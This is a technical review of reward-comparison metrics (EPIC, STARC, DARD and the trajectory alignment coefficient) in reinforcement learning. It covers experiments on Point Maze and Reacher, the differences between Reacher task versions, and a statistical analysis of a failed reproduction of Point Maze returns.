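Gleave and colleagues computed each reward's distance from the ground truth under three coverage distributions: the transitions of a policy that acts at random, those of an expert, and those of a mixture that switches between random and expert behaviour during an episode. These are the EPIC distances from Gleave and colleagues, including one for Mirage, a reward designed to break the measures:

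| Reward | Random policy | Expert | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 |

The distances are easier to interpret when converted back into correlations. Under the random policy, the correlation with the ground truth is 0.99 for the preference reward, 0.35 for the state-only AIRL reward, and −0.20 for the state-action AIRL reward. The last is worse than an unrelated reward, which would have a correlation of 0.

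These figures neither directly support nor refute the explanation for AIRL's gap. If AIRL's rewards were reasonable on the route that a good policy takes, the distances under the expert's transitions should be small, but they are 0.520 and 0.930. However, the canonical form also uses the reward's values for those impossible jumps, on which AIRL never trained, and bad values there can make the distance large even if the reward is right on every real transition.

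Leaving Mirage aside, the two rewards with small distances produced good policies in both mazes, and the two with large distances produced bad ones. Gleave and colleagues conclude that the distance predicts the return. They also found that distance and regret (the return lost compared to the ground truth) moved closely together across checkpoints saved while the reward models were training. But the final results form only two clusters of two rewards each, and the distances rank the two better rewards in the wrong order for the test maze, where preferences beat regression.

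The first version has a clearer exception. Under the random policy, the state-action AIRL reward had a larger distance than the state-only reward (0.548 against 0.488), but it led to a better return in the training maze (−6.91 against −28.5). Gleave and colleagues interpret that version's results as showing that rewards with a high EPIC distance fail in the test maze but sometimes work in the training maze. On that interpretation, a large distance suggests that a reward will transfer poorly but doesn't predict how well it will work in the training maze.

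EPIC depends less on the coverage distribution than the baselines, ERC and NPEC. With EPIC, the state-only AIRL reward is about eight times as far from the ground truth as the preference reward under random transitions, and five times as far under expert transitions. The same ratio falls from 22 to 1.5 with ERC, and from 96 to 2 with NPEC.

Gleave and colleagues also tried four deliberately bad coverage distributions. One of them, "Jail", confines a random policy to a tiny square that excludes the goal. Under Jail, the regression reward's EPIC distance rises to 0.705, above the state-action AIRL reward's 0.558. They report that EPIC's ranking changed under only one of the four distributions and NPEC's under two. However, in their table the two AIRL rewards also swap places under EPIC on the transitions of a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal. Counting that change, EPIC's ranking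 was no more stable than NPEC's on these tests, though swapping two failed rewards matters less than ranking the best reward behind a failed one.

### Mirage

Mirage equals the ground-truth reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. A random policy rarely reaches that spot, and an expert has no reason to go there. Mirage is therefore closer to the ground truth under both coverage distributions than the regression reward, the best of the learned rewards. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4 in the training maze and −29.1 in the test maze.

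Mirage had a large distance, 0.397, only with the mixture. The expert part takes the agent around the wall, and the random part then makes it stray from the route. With the expert's transitions, the baselines also gave Mirage distances near zero, below 0.00001 for ERC and 0.006 for NPEC.

The rollout method detected the problem. Since Mirage matches the ground truth everywhere else, the low returns mean that the trained policies found the false goal. Unlike sampling from a fixed distribution, policy training searches for places with high reward, which include places where the reward is too high by mistake. Gleave and colleagues recommend a coverage distribution that is broad over plausible transitions, but the mixture worked here because random steps from the expert's route happened to lead past the false goal. In a larger environment, any practical sample could miss a false goal like this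 one.

### What the regret bound guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small enough EPIC distance limits how much return an agent can lose. For finite environments, if A is the true reward and B the learned one,

regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R_A‖ · D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R_A‖ is the typical size of the true reward, measured by its root mean square over the coverage distribution. K measures how poorly that distribution covers the two optimal policies. If a transition is 50 times as frequent under one of these policies at some step as it is in the coverage distribution, K must be at least 50.

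The 16 is the product of three factors. The proof splits the regret into two differences between returns and bounds each separately, which gives a factor of 2. Converting the EPIC distance into an average gap between the rescaled rewards gives another factor of 2. Undoing the rescaling gives the remaining factor of 4, because the canonical reward has four terms, none larger on average than the original reward. The division by 1 − γ comes from adding up the discounted error over all future steps.

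At γ = 0.99, the factor 16/(1 − γ) is 1,600. If every reward is either 1 or −1, ‖R_A‖ is 1 and discounted returns lie between −100 and 100, so regret can't exceed 200. Even with K = 1, the bound exceeds 200 when the distance is above 0.125, and at the preference reward's distance of 0.069 it still allows a regret of 110. K = 1 is also unrealistic, since the coverage distribution would have to match both optimal policies exactly at every step. With uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 405 for a three-by-three grid with five actions. At that value, the bound is below 200 only if the distance is below about 0.0003.

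For continuous environments such as Point Maze, the proof assumes that rewards change gradually from place to place. The bound then includes a term for how far the policies' transitions lie from the coverage distribution, instead of K alone. Mirage is compatible with both versions of the bound. Its optimal policy spends its time at a spot that rarely appears in the random and expert distributions, so the bound allows almost any loss.

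The theorem is more useful as a statement about the limit. As the distance goes to zero, so does the regret, under any dynamics that the coverage distribution accounts for. Rollouts give no such assurance about environments in which nobody has trained a policy. However, a large distance need not cause any regret. If the environment moves the agent to a random state whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same, so even a completely wrong reward causes no regret. Gleave and colleagues conclude that no distance can put a lower bound on regret in every environment.

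In principle, the distance can also help when the true reward is hard to query. A benchmark's creators could fit a proxy reward to a large set of human data once, and others could then compare their reward models to it. If the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and a new model is within 0.10 of the proxy, the new model is within 0.15 of the true reward.

### STARC

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), which Gleave co-authored, criticised EPIC and proposed a family of measures to replace it. Its main objection is to the ‖R_A‖ in the regret bound. In practice, an agent's loss of return matters relative to the difference in return between the best and worst policies, and this difference can be tiny even when the reward's values are huge. For example, two rewards might share enormous values on transitions that can never happen and be exact opposites on all the others. An EPIC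 distance that covers every transition could then be close to 0, although the best policy for one reward is the worst for the other.

STARC measures (the name stands for standardised reward comparison) follow the same plan as EPIC, which is to convert to a canonical form, rescale and compare. The canonical form must remove potential shaping and also a second kind of harmless change. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Paying 1 more for the first outcome and 1 less for the second does not change the expected reward of the action, so no policy's expected return changes. EPIC counts such changes as real differences. The canonical form that Skalse and colleagues mostly use is

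c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is the next state that the environment actually produces, E is the average over those states, and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. This is the advantage of action a over that policy's usual behaviour.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. They also proved that the distance gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, measured as a share of the full range of returns, so a small distance is necessary and sufficient for small worst-case regret. This doesn't contradict Gleave's argument against lower bounds, because a STARC distance applies to one environment, while EPIC is meant to work without knowing the dynamics. Judging a reward for Point Maze's test maze would require recomputing the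 STARC distance with the wall moved.

One experiment tested 223 measures of how different two rewards are, using 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.856 for the corresponding STARC measure, and 0.782 for DARD, a variant of EPIC that takes the dynamics into account. The details of the calculation mattered more than the choice between these measures. When EPIC's canonical form was used with a different way of rescaling and comparing rewards, the correlation dropped to 0.052.

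These environments are small enough to compute everything exactly. On Reacher, a two-jointed arm, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate V with a neural network and the rest by sampling. Distances there range from 0 to 2, and unrelated rewards are about 1.41 apart. A shaped copy of the ground truth should be at distance 0 from it but came out at 0.90, and the ground truth with its sign reversed should be at 2 but came out at 1.71. Skalse and colleagues attribute the inflated values to noise that always counts as positive, which explains the first error but not the second, where the estimate is too low. Independent noise in the two canonical rewards would explain both, because it makes any two rewards look less related and moves every distance towards 1.41. The rewards were still in the expected order, so on a task like this the estimate can rank rewards but can't establish that one of them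 is correct.

### Comparing rankings of trajectories

A more recent measure, the trajectory alignment coefficient, does not need a ground-truth reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced it to measure how well a reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's. It is based on Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic for comparing rankings. Without ties, it is the share of trajectory pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

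If a user ranks three states A, B, C and the reward model ranks them A, C, B, the rankings agree on two of the three pairs and disagree on one. The coefficient is then 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33, which reveals an error that wouldn't show up in a rollout ending at A. The coefficient also works with partial rankings, so the user doesn't have to rank everything.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient was originally a tool for people who write rewards by hand, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends it to reward learning. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses it to compare learned rewards with the simulator's own. The paper's method, R4, had the highest coefficient on two of three tasks, with 0.72 for a walking robot and 0.63 for a standing humanoid. On the third, a running cheetah, R4 reached 0.60, compared to 0.88 for PEBBLE, an earlier preference-based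 method.

The paper computes these values on trajectories encountered during training. If each method's score comes from its own run, the methods were not tested equally, because trajectories that range from very good to very bad are easier to rank than similar ones. Ranking single trajectories by return also has ERC's weakness, since shaping can change the order when episodes start or end in different states. A reward like Mirage would get a perfect coefficient on any set of trajectories that avoid the false goal.

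## Reacher and reward comparison under realistic dynamics

EPIC compares reward functions partly on transitions that no agent could make. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, argued that this makes EPIC unreliable for learned rewards, which are trained only on real transitions. They proposed a variant, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), and tested it on a modified version of Reacher, a simulated robot arm. Several other reward-learning papers report results on "Reacher", but they don't all use the same task.

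### The standard task

Reacher is a two-jointed arm that moves in a plane. Its free end, the fingertip, has to get close to a target placed at random in each episode. According to *Reacher*, the Farama Foundation's documentation page for the current version, the agent observes ten numbers: the sines and cosines of the two joint angles, the joints' angular velocities, the target's coordinates, and the horizontal and vertical distance between fingertip and target. An action sets a torque between −1 and 1 at each joint. The simulator advances by two steps of 0.01 seconds per action, and every episode lasts 50 actions, or one second.

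The ground-truth reward is

R = −‖fingertip − target‖ − w‖a‖²,

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared torques and w is a weight. If the fingertip is 0.1 metres from the target and the torques are 0.3 and 0.4, the reward with w = 1 is −0.1 − 0.25 = −0.35. The reward is never positive, so returns are negative, and the best policies move to the target quickly and then hold still with almost no torque.

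### How DARD differs from EPIC

In Reacher, EPIC compares rewards on transitions that can move the arm from any configuration to any other in a single step. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A reward network will output a value for such a transition, but nothing in its training data ensures that the value is correct.

Wulfe and colleagues agree that two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions can reasonably count as different when nothing is known about the dynamics, which is the case EPIC is designed for. But in many physical systems the dynamics hardly change between training and use, and DARD takes advantage of this. It transforms a reward R into

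C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γM₁ − M₂ − γM₃.

Here M₁, M₂ and M₃ are average rewards. To compute them, DARD draws a random action A, a state S′ that the environment could produce from s, and a state S″ that it could produce from s′. Each term has its own job:

- R(s, a, s′) is the reward of the transition itself.
- M₁ is the average of R(s′, A, S″), the reward for the next move. Adding γM₁ cancels the potential of s′.
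- M₂ is the average of R(s, A, S′), the reward for the actions available in s. Subtracting it cancels the potential of s.
- M₃ is the average of R(S′, A, S″). Subtracting γM₃ cancels the potentials of S′ and S″, which the other two averages have introduced.

The last term is a compromise because it pairs a state one step away from s with a state one step away from s′, and the environment may not allow a direct move between them. Drawing S″ from the states that can follow S′ would make every move possible, but then the potentials would no longer cancel. After the transformation, DARD computes the Pearson distance between two rewards over a coverage distribution, as EPIC does.

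Wulfe and colleagues illustrate the difference between EPIC and DARD with a step from position 1 to position 2 on a line, where the true reward is zero everywhere but shaping has been added. For a numerical example, suppose the positions run from 0 to 10 and the agent can move one place left, stay, or move one place right. With γ = 0.9 and a potential equal to the position, the shaped reward is 0.9 times the new position minus the old one. EPIC averages over all eleven positions, while DARD uses only the positions the agent can reach in one move, which are 0 to 2 from position 1 and 1 to 3 from position 2.

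| Term | EPIC | DARD |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the step from 1 to 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Plus discounted average for leaving 2 | +2.25 | −0.18 |
| Minus average for leaving 1 | −3.50 | +0.10 |
| Minus discounted average of the last term | +0.45 | −0.72 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

Both methods recover the true reward of zero. Now suppose a network has learned the shaped reward perfectly for short moves, but its output for the jump from 1 to 10 is too high by 5. This raises EPIC's average for leaving position 1 by 5/11, or about 0.45. EPIC subtracts that average from every step out of position 1, so the canonical rewards of these real steps are wrong even though the network's outputs for them are correct. DARD is unaffected because it never evaluates a jump of more than three places here.

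DARD needs a transition model, which can be the simulator or a network trained to predict the next state. For Reacher, Wulfe and colleagues used a grid of 16 actions, so DARD's last term averages over 256 combinations per transition. With 100,000 transitions, that is about 26 million reward evaluations, compared with just over a billion for EPIC with the settings they took from Gleave and colleagues.

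### The Reacher experiment

Wulfe and colleagues modified Reacher by adding a reward for being within a certain distance of the target and running the simulator for five steps per action instead of two. Both changes increase the differences in reward between neighbouring transitions. DARD compares each transition with its neighbours by subtracting rewards, so when the rewards are nearly equal, little remains except the reward model's noise. DARD did badly on the original Point Maze for this reason. Standard Reacher also has a smooth reward and short steps, so DARD's results on the modified task may not carry over to it.

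The comparison covers six rewards. The first three are the ground truth, a shaped version of it, and a "feasibility" reward, which equals the shaped reward on possible transitions and is random noise on impossible ones. Two more are networks that learned the shaped reward by regression, one from real transitions and the other from randomly paired states like those that EPIC evaluates. The sixth is a network trained on synthetic preferences. Wulfe and colleagues repeated the whole procedure, including data collection and reward learning, with five seeds, so their standard errors include variation between reward models, unlike Gleave and colleagues' intervals for Point Maze.

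The table shows each reward's distance from the ground-truth reward, measured on transitions from a random policy and from an expert. It also shows the mean return, with standard error, of PPO policies trained on each reward.

| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | DARD, random | DARD, expert | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 ± 1.1 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 ± 3.2 |
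| Feasibility | 0.529 | 0.221 | 0 | 0 | 83.4 ± 0.7 |
| Regression, random pairs | 0.027 | 0.061 | 0.031 | 0.130 | 80.4 ± 0.9 |
| Regression | 0.182 | 0.175 | 0.050 | 0.184 | 82.3 ± 1.3 |
| Preferences | 0.165 | 0.170 | 0.064 | 0.251 | 32.8 ± 5.0 |

Policies trained on the regression reward did as well as those trained on the ground truth, while the preference reward led to a loss of 60%. Yet EPIC places the preference reward slightly closer to the ground truth. Under random actions, the two EPIC distances have standard errors of 0.011 and 0.004, so the gap of 0.017 between them is only about 1.5 times its own standard error. The gap is even smaller under the expert's transitions. EPIC therefore can't distinguish the two rewards, even though their returns differ by 50 points. DARD ranks them correctly, with a gap of almost five standard errors under random actions and more than three under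 the expert's transitions.

The two regression rewards are the best evidence for Wulfe's explanation. They used the same kind of network and led to similar returns, but training on random pairs reduced the EPIC distance from 0.182 to 0.027. Most of the 0.182 distance must therefore come from transitions that never happen.

However, DARD's values are hard to interpret on their own. The return changes little between distances of 0 and 0.050, then collapses between 0.050 and 0.064, although these last two distances correspond to correlations of 0.995 and 0.992 with the ground truth. Someone who knew only the DARD distances could have guessed which reward was worse, but not that it was nearly useless. The preference reward may also be better than its return suggests, since PPO may have failed to optimise it.

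Only one of the six rewards led to bad policies, so Wulfe and colleagues also trained policies on 128 handwritten rewards with random weights for the distance to the target, the torques and the goal bonus. Smaller DARD distances went with higher returns, but both depended heavily on whether the goal bonus was positive or negative. When it was negative, the policy learned to stay away from the target. Some rewards with small distances still led to low returns because they consisted almost entirely of the goal bonus, which PPO rarely found in the time available. Others had large distances under random transitions because they barely penalised torque, but still led to high returns because the policy swung the arm hard for only a few steps and then rested on the target.

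In Wulfe and colleagues' other environment, Bouncing Balls, the agent has to reach a goal without hitting balls that bounce around it. The EPIC distance between the regression reward and the ground truth is 0.690, almost as large as for an unrelated reward, although policies trained on the regression reward did better than those trained on the ground truth (12.0 against 9.6). The DARD distance is 0.028. EPIC fails more badly here than on Reacher, but Wulfe and colleagues deliberately gave the reward models input features that behave badly on impossible transitions, such as the squared distance between the old and the new state.

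In the small random environments of *STARC*, DARD predicted regret only slightly better than EPIC. The rewards were random tables whose values were no less accurate on impossible transitions than on possible ones, so DARD had no extra errors to avoid.

DARD also worked with a learned transition model, though on Reacher this made the distances under the expert's transitions too small (0.143 instead of 0.184 for regression). The model overestimated how far the fingertip would move, placing it clearly outside the goal area, where rewards are easier to predict. Such errors can hide a bad reward, as in Wulfe and colleagues' example of a driving model trained on data with hardly any collisions. If the model never predicts a collision, DARD may rate two rewards as equivalent when they differ only in how they treat collisions, unless the coverage distribution includes collisions.

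### Preference learning on the standard Reacher

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) ran preference learning on Reacher without a goal bonus or longer steps. They studied reward models that predict preferences well but lead to bad behaviour when a policy optimises them.

They trained an expert policy on the ground-truth reward and made it worse by replacing between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. This produced 40, 120 or 324 episodes, and a script compared every possible pair by ground-truth return, for a total of 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. They then fitted a reward model, froze it, and trained a new policy on it with SAC for a million steps. The results are means over three seeds:

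| Training comparisons | Test accuracy | Return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 93.9% | −13.3 | 4.0% |
| 7,140 | 96.2% | −11.9 | 5.3% |
| 52,326 | 96.6% | −42.7 | 10.0% |
| Ground-truth reward | – | −5.6 | 82.7% |

The reward model with the most training data predicted new comparisons most accurately, but the policy trained on it had by far the lowest return. That policy folded the arm and spun it as fast as it could. It would rank first by success rate, because it reached the target more often than the other two policies. All three nearly always missed, but the other two still had returns of around −12 or −13, so most of the additional loss is probably the penalty for the torque used in spinning.

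Tien and colleagues also scored both policies with the learned reward. The spinning policy earned 45.0, and the policy trained on the ground truth earned 3.4. SAC had therefore optimized the learned reward successfully, and the spinning resulted from a flaw in the reward model. The same check would show whether PPO or the preference reward caused the return of 32.8 in Wulfe's experiment.

The arm spins because fast-moving states in the training data had slightly higher rewards on average, so the reward model learned a small bonus for angular velocity. This bonus barely affected comparisons between training episodes, in which the arm never moved very fast, but a policy can move the arm far faster than it moved in the data and earn more reward from the bonus than from reaching the target. The reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but it ranked a spinning folded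 arm above both.

Removing the inputs that don't affect the ground-truth reward, such as joint angles and velocities, improved performance drastically. But this requires knowing which inputs matter, which is part of what the reward model should learn in a real application. Tien and colleagues also tried to keep the policy close to the training data by using another network to penalize unfamiliar states. The policy learned to exploit that network too and performed even worse.

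EPIC can miss this kind of failure. Tien and colleagues compared reward networks of two sizes. By EPIC distance, the larger network was closer to the ground truth on the transitions used for reward learning (0.210 against 0.233) but farther from it on the transitions that occurred during policy training (0.707 against 0.598). Unrelated rewards have a distance of 0.707. DARD probably has the same problem, since it only evaluates rewards near the coverage distribution, and neither random nor expert transitions include an arm spinning at full speed. One can add such transitions after training a policy on the reward, but these distances are meant to avoid policy training.

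These results seem to conflict with those of Christiano and colleagues, who succeeded on simulated robots, including Reacher, with far fewer comparisons. They collected new comparisons throughout training, so if the policy had started to spin, the script would have ranked the spinning lower. Tien and colleagues also tried this. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten episodes from the latest policy, added comparisons with them to the data, and continued training both networks. The policies stayed poor even though accuracy stayed high. Christiano and colleagues also compared short clips and left out the torque penalty, so it isn't clear which difference between the experiments matters.

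The same failure occurs outside Reacher. On a task where a robot feeds a patient, the reward model had a test accuracy of 97.6%, but the policy trained with it had a success rate of 60%, compared to 99% with the ground-truth reward. In nearly all training episodes the spoon approached from the front, and the reward model gave higher reward the further the spoon moved in that direction, even behind the patient's head.

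HalfCheetah was an exception. With the largest data set, the policy trained on the learned reward earned a return of only 1,237, against 3,447 for one trained on the ground truth. But the learned reward still ranked the two correctly, with scores of 191 and 816 respectively, and Tien and colleagues attribute the low return to policy training. They think HalfCheetah's reward was easier to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives as an input. Returns were low on both Reacher and HalfCheetah, and only the scores under the learned reward show that the problems were different.

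### Other tasks called Reacher

DeepMind Control, a separate collection of simulated tasks, has its own Reacher. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) modified this version by removing the target from the agent's observation, replacing the reward with the negative distance to the target, and halving the time limit.

In the standard Reacher task, the target is visible and moves between episodes, so the reward model must learn that the fingertip should be near the target wherever it is. In Hejna and Sadigh's version, the target is hidden and stays in one place, so the reward model must learn its position from the comparisons. They trained a reward model on scripted comparisons for 12 other target positions so that it could adapt to a new one after a few comparisons from a person.

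Four people each trained one policy with this method and one with PEBBLE, answering 48 questions per policy. The new method did better for all four. Its performance began to decline when a person agreed with the ground-truth reward on less than 75% of the questions. But PEBBLE had no access to the earlier data from the other 12 positions, so the comparison mainly shows how useful that data is. It provides little evidence about preference learning on the standard task, where nobody has to infer a target from comparisons.

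The Farama Foundation's own libraries include other variants of the task. *mo reacher* has four targets and nine possible actions. It returns four separate rewards, each equal to 1 − 4d², where d is the distance to one of the targets, so the rewards can be positive. *ma reacher* splits control of the arm between several agents and uses the standard reward. Its version 1 switched from version 4 of the standard task to version 5, so corrections to the standard reward also affect it.

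### Corrections between versions

The standard Reacher task has also changed. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the first versions of these robot tasks date from 2016, and version 2 followed in 2018 with a newer simulator interface, mujoco-py. Reacher has no version 3. Version 4 switched to the interface DeepMind released after acquiring MuJoCo, and the Farama Foundation announced version 5 in October 2024.

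Version 5 corrects an error in Reacher's reward by calculating the distance to the target after each action instead of before it. The changelog doesn't give the effect on returns, but it can be calculated for a fixed sequence of movements. Let dₜ be the distance after t of the 50 actions. The old return subtracts d₀ to d₄₉, and the new one subtracts d₁ to d₅₀, so the new return is higher by d₀ − d₅₀. If the fingertip starts 0.2 metres from the target and ends on it, the return rises by 0.2. That is about 4% of the size of the −5.6 return that Tien's policies achieved with the ground-truth reward, and much smaller than the gap between good and bad reward models.

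The correction matters more for the design of a reward model. A network that receives the current state and the action can read the distance directly from its input in version 4, but in version 5 it also needs the next state or has to predict where the arm will go. Version 5 also removes an observation value that was always zero, leaving ten values instead of eleven, so policies and reward models saved under version 4 don't work in version 5 without changes.

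The torque penalty could cause much larger differences. The Farama Foundation lists a default weight of 0.1 for version 5, but says on the same page that the defaults are effectively the same as in version 4. Tien and colleagues, who used the older Gym library, give the penalty as the full squared torque, which means a weight of 1. The 0.1 may be a documentation error, perhaps copied from the related Pusher task, which has the same listed value. If a policy applied a torque of 0.5 at both joints throughout an episode, the penalty would be 25 with a weight of 1 and 2.5 with a weight of 0.1, so anyone comparing returns should check the weight in the code.

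Rerunning old experiments is also becoming harder. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, version 1.2.0 of the Gymnasium library moved the version 2 tasks to a separate package in June 2025, because nobody maintains mujoco-py any more. The Farama Foundation recommends version 5 of the tasks and keeps version 4 for reproducibility.

### Which Reacher returns can be compared

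The main versions used for reward learning differ in ways that change the return directly:

| Source | Target | Ground-truth reward | Reported result with ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tien and colleagues | Visible, random | Distance and torque penalty | −5.6 |
| Wulfe and colleagues | Visible, random | Distance and torque penalty, goal bonus | 82.4 |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Hidden, fixed | Distance only | Score of 1 after rescaling |

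Returns from the standard task in versions 4 and 5 are comparable to within a few tenths of a point if the torque weight is the same and both papers report undiscounted sums over 50 steps. The simulator interface changed between versions 2 and 4, and the changelog lists no measurements of the effect on Reacher, so it would be unwise to interpret small differences between those versions. Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalty, so their returns aren't comparable with these.

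Wulfe's returns can't be compared with any of these, since a return of 32.8 is a failure on Wulfe's task and impossible on the standard one. Subtracting the ground-truth result doesn't make them comparable either. The preference reward lowered the return by about 50 points in Wulfe's experiment and 37 in Tien's, but much of the loss probably comes from missed goal bonuses in Wulfe's and from wasted torque in Tien's.

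Hejna and Sadigh rescale their returns so that a random policy scores 0 and a fully trained SAC policy scores 1. This removes the differences in units, and other papers could do the same if they reported the return of a random policy. But a score of 0.8 for finding one hidden target would still not be comparable to 0.8 for following a visible one, because the reward models had to learn different things.

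## The attempt to reproduce the Point Maze returns

In an appendix explaining why DARD did badly on the original Point Maze, Wulfe and colleagues also report a failed reproduction. They had to train their own regression reward to compute distances in the maze. They used the same reward-learning settings as Gleave and colleagues and then trained policies on the learned reward, but were "unable to exactly reproduce the episode returns". They mention this in a table caption and do not discuss the cause.

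The repeat covers only regression, one of the original experiment's four methods. It leaves out preference comparison and both versions of AIRL, so it can't be used to check the large gap between AIRL's training-time policy and new policies. Wulfe and colleagues never mention moving the wall, so their returns presumably come from the training maze. Still, regression should be the easiest of the four methods to reproduce, because its network is trained on the true reward of every transition.

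### The returns side by side

| Reward | Gleave and colleagues, mean (95% interval) | Wulfe and colleagues, mean ± standard error | 95% interval from that standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | −5.19 (−6.04 to −4.46) | −4.73 ± 0.48 | −6.06 to −3.40 |
| Regression | −5.47 (−6.26 to −4.70) | −8.02 ± 0.95 | −10.66 to −5.38 |

The policies in the repeat did slightly better than the original ones when trained on the ground-truth reward, but much worse when trained on the regression reward. Training on the learned reward instead of the true one lowered the return by 0.28 points in the original and 3.29 in the repeat.

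The standard error is the standard deviation across runs divided by the square root of the number of runs. With many runs, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean. Wulfe and colleagues had only five runs, which give a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the right multiplier is 2.78. The resulting interval for regression overlaps the original one between −6.26 and −5.38 and just includes the original mean of −5.47. A multiplier of 1.96 would give an interval from −9.88 to −6.16, which excludes that mean, so whether the repeat looks like a clear failure depends on the multiplier.

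Overlapping intervals don't show that two means are equal, though. The difference between them, 2.55 points, is a better guide. The original interval implies a standard error of about 0.4, and combining this with the reproduction's 0.95 gives a standard error of about 1.03 for the difference. Its 95% interval runs from just below 0 to about 5.1, so the data are barely compatible with no difference and equally compatible with a drop of five points. Even the worst of these values is far better than the −27.3 and −30.7 that new policies earned on AIRL's rewards, so the original contrast between regression and AIRL doesn't depend on which regression figure is right.

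The gap between the ground truth and regression within the repeat is better established. It is 3.29 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 5.9 if the runs are independent. Both returns come from the same research group and presumably the same code, so a difference in how the two groups calculate returns can't have created this gap by itself.

One unlucky run can't explain the lower mean either. The five results have a mean of −8.02 and a standard error of 0.95, so leaving out the worst one raises the mean by at most one standard error, to −7.07. Even the best three can't have averaged more than −6.47, which is still below the original interval. Most of the runs must therefore have gone worse than the original figures would suggest.

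### What a seed repeats

As on Reacher, Wulfe and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with each of their five seeds, while Gleave and colleagues used their nine seeds to repeat only policy training, apparently on a single regression model. The original interval of −6.26 to −4.70 therefore doesn't include the variation between regression models, which matters because anyone who repeats the experiment trains a new one.

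The spread of the results fits this explanation. The ground-truth runs have no reward model to retrain, and their standard deviation is similar in the two experiments, about 1.1 in the repeat and 1.2 in the original. For regression, it is about 2.1 in the repeat and still 1.2 in the original. If policy training contributes 1.2 in both, differences between reward models contribute about √(2.1² − 1.2²) ≈ 1.7 in the repeat. The original mean is 2.55 points above the repeat's, or about 1.5 times this amount, so Gleave and colleagues may simply have had a fairly good regression model. This estimate is rough, because with five runs the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one.

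With spreads of this size, each group would need about nine seeds to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.5 points, and about 46 seeds for a difference of one point. In the original training maze, regression and preference comparison differed by only 0.10 points.

Wulfe and colleagues suggest in their reproducibility statement that their standard errors provide reasonable bounds for reproduced results, but those bounds are too narrow. If someone repeated an experiment perfectly with five new seeds, the new mean would fall within one standard error of the old one only about half the time, because both means vary by chance. It would fall inside the old 95% interval about 88% of the time.

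### The settings of both experiments

Wulfe and colleagues list their PPO settings for Bouncing Balls and Reacher but do not say whether they used the same settings in Point Maze. The table marks the details they do not specify.

| Setting | Gleave and colleagues | Wulfe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PPO library | Stable Baselines | RLlib (other tasks) |
| Steps of policy training | 1 million | 8 or 10 million (other tasks); unstated for Point Maze |
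| Discount γ in PPO | 0.99 | 0.95 (other tasks) |
| PPO learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0005 (other tasks) |
| Parallel environments | 8 | 320 (other tasks) |
| Transitions per PPO batch | 4,096 | 20,480, from 64 steps in each environment (other tasks) |
| Minibatches × passes over each batch | 4 × 4 | 10 × 2 (other tasks) |
| Policy network | Unstated | Two layers of 256 units (other tasks) |
| Reward network | Two layers of 32 units | Same as original; two layers of 256 on other tasks |
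| Regression batch and learning rate | 4,096 and 0.02 | Same as original; 2,048 and 0.0002 on other tasks |
| Regression training | 10 million steps | Same as original |
| Segment length for preferences | 5 | No preference reward in Point Maze; 15 or 25 on other tasks |
| Seeds | 9 | 5 |
| What a seed repeats | Policy training | Data collection, reward learning, policy training |
| Reported return | Unclear whether discounted | Undiscounted |

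PPO's entropy coefficient (0.01) and clipping range (0.2) are the same in both lists.

Gleave and colleagues also do not specify one of the reward-learning settings, the coverage distribution they used to train the regression model behind the reported returns. They drew every regression batch from "the coverage distribution", but they used three of these for Point Maze (random, expert and mixture). The choice matters because a network trained mostly on an expert's movement near the goal will make different errors from one trained on random movement.

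### Possible causes

The only documented differences for this task are the number of seeds and what is repeated for each seed. The other explanations are guesses, though some fit the figures better than others.

PPO did slightly better on the ground-truth reward in the repeat than in the original, so its settings can't have been bad in general. If differences in PPO lowered the returns, they must have done so only when the reward was learned. This makes the discount an unlikely cause. At γ = 0.95, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 8% of its value, compared with 61% at γ = 0.99. Discounting this heavily might hurt an agent that has to walk around a wall, but it would hurt the agent on the ground-truth reward as well.

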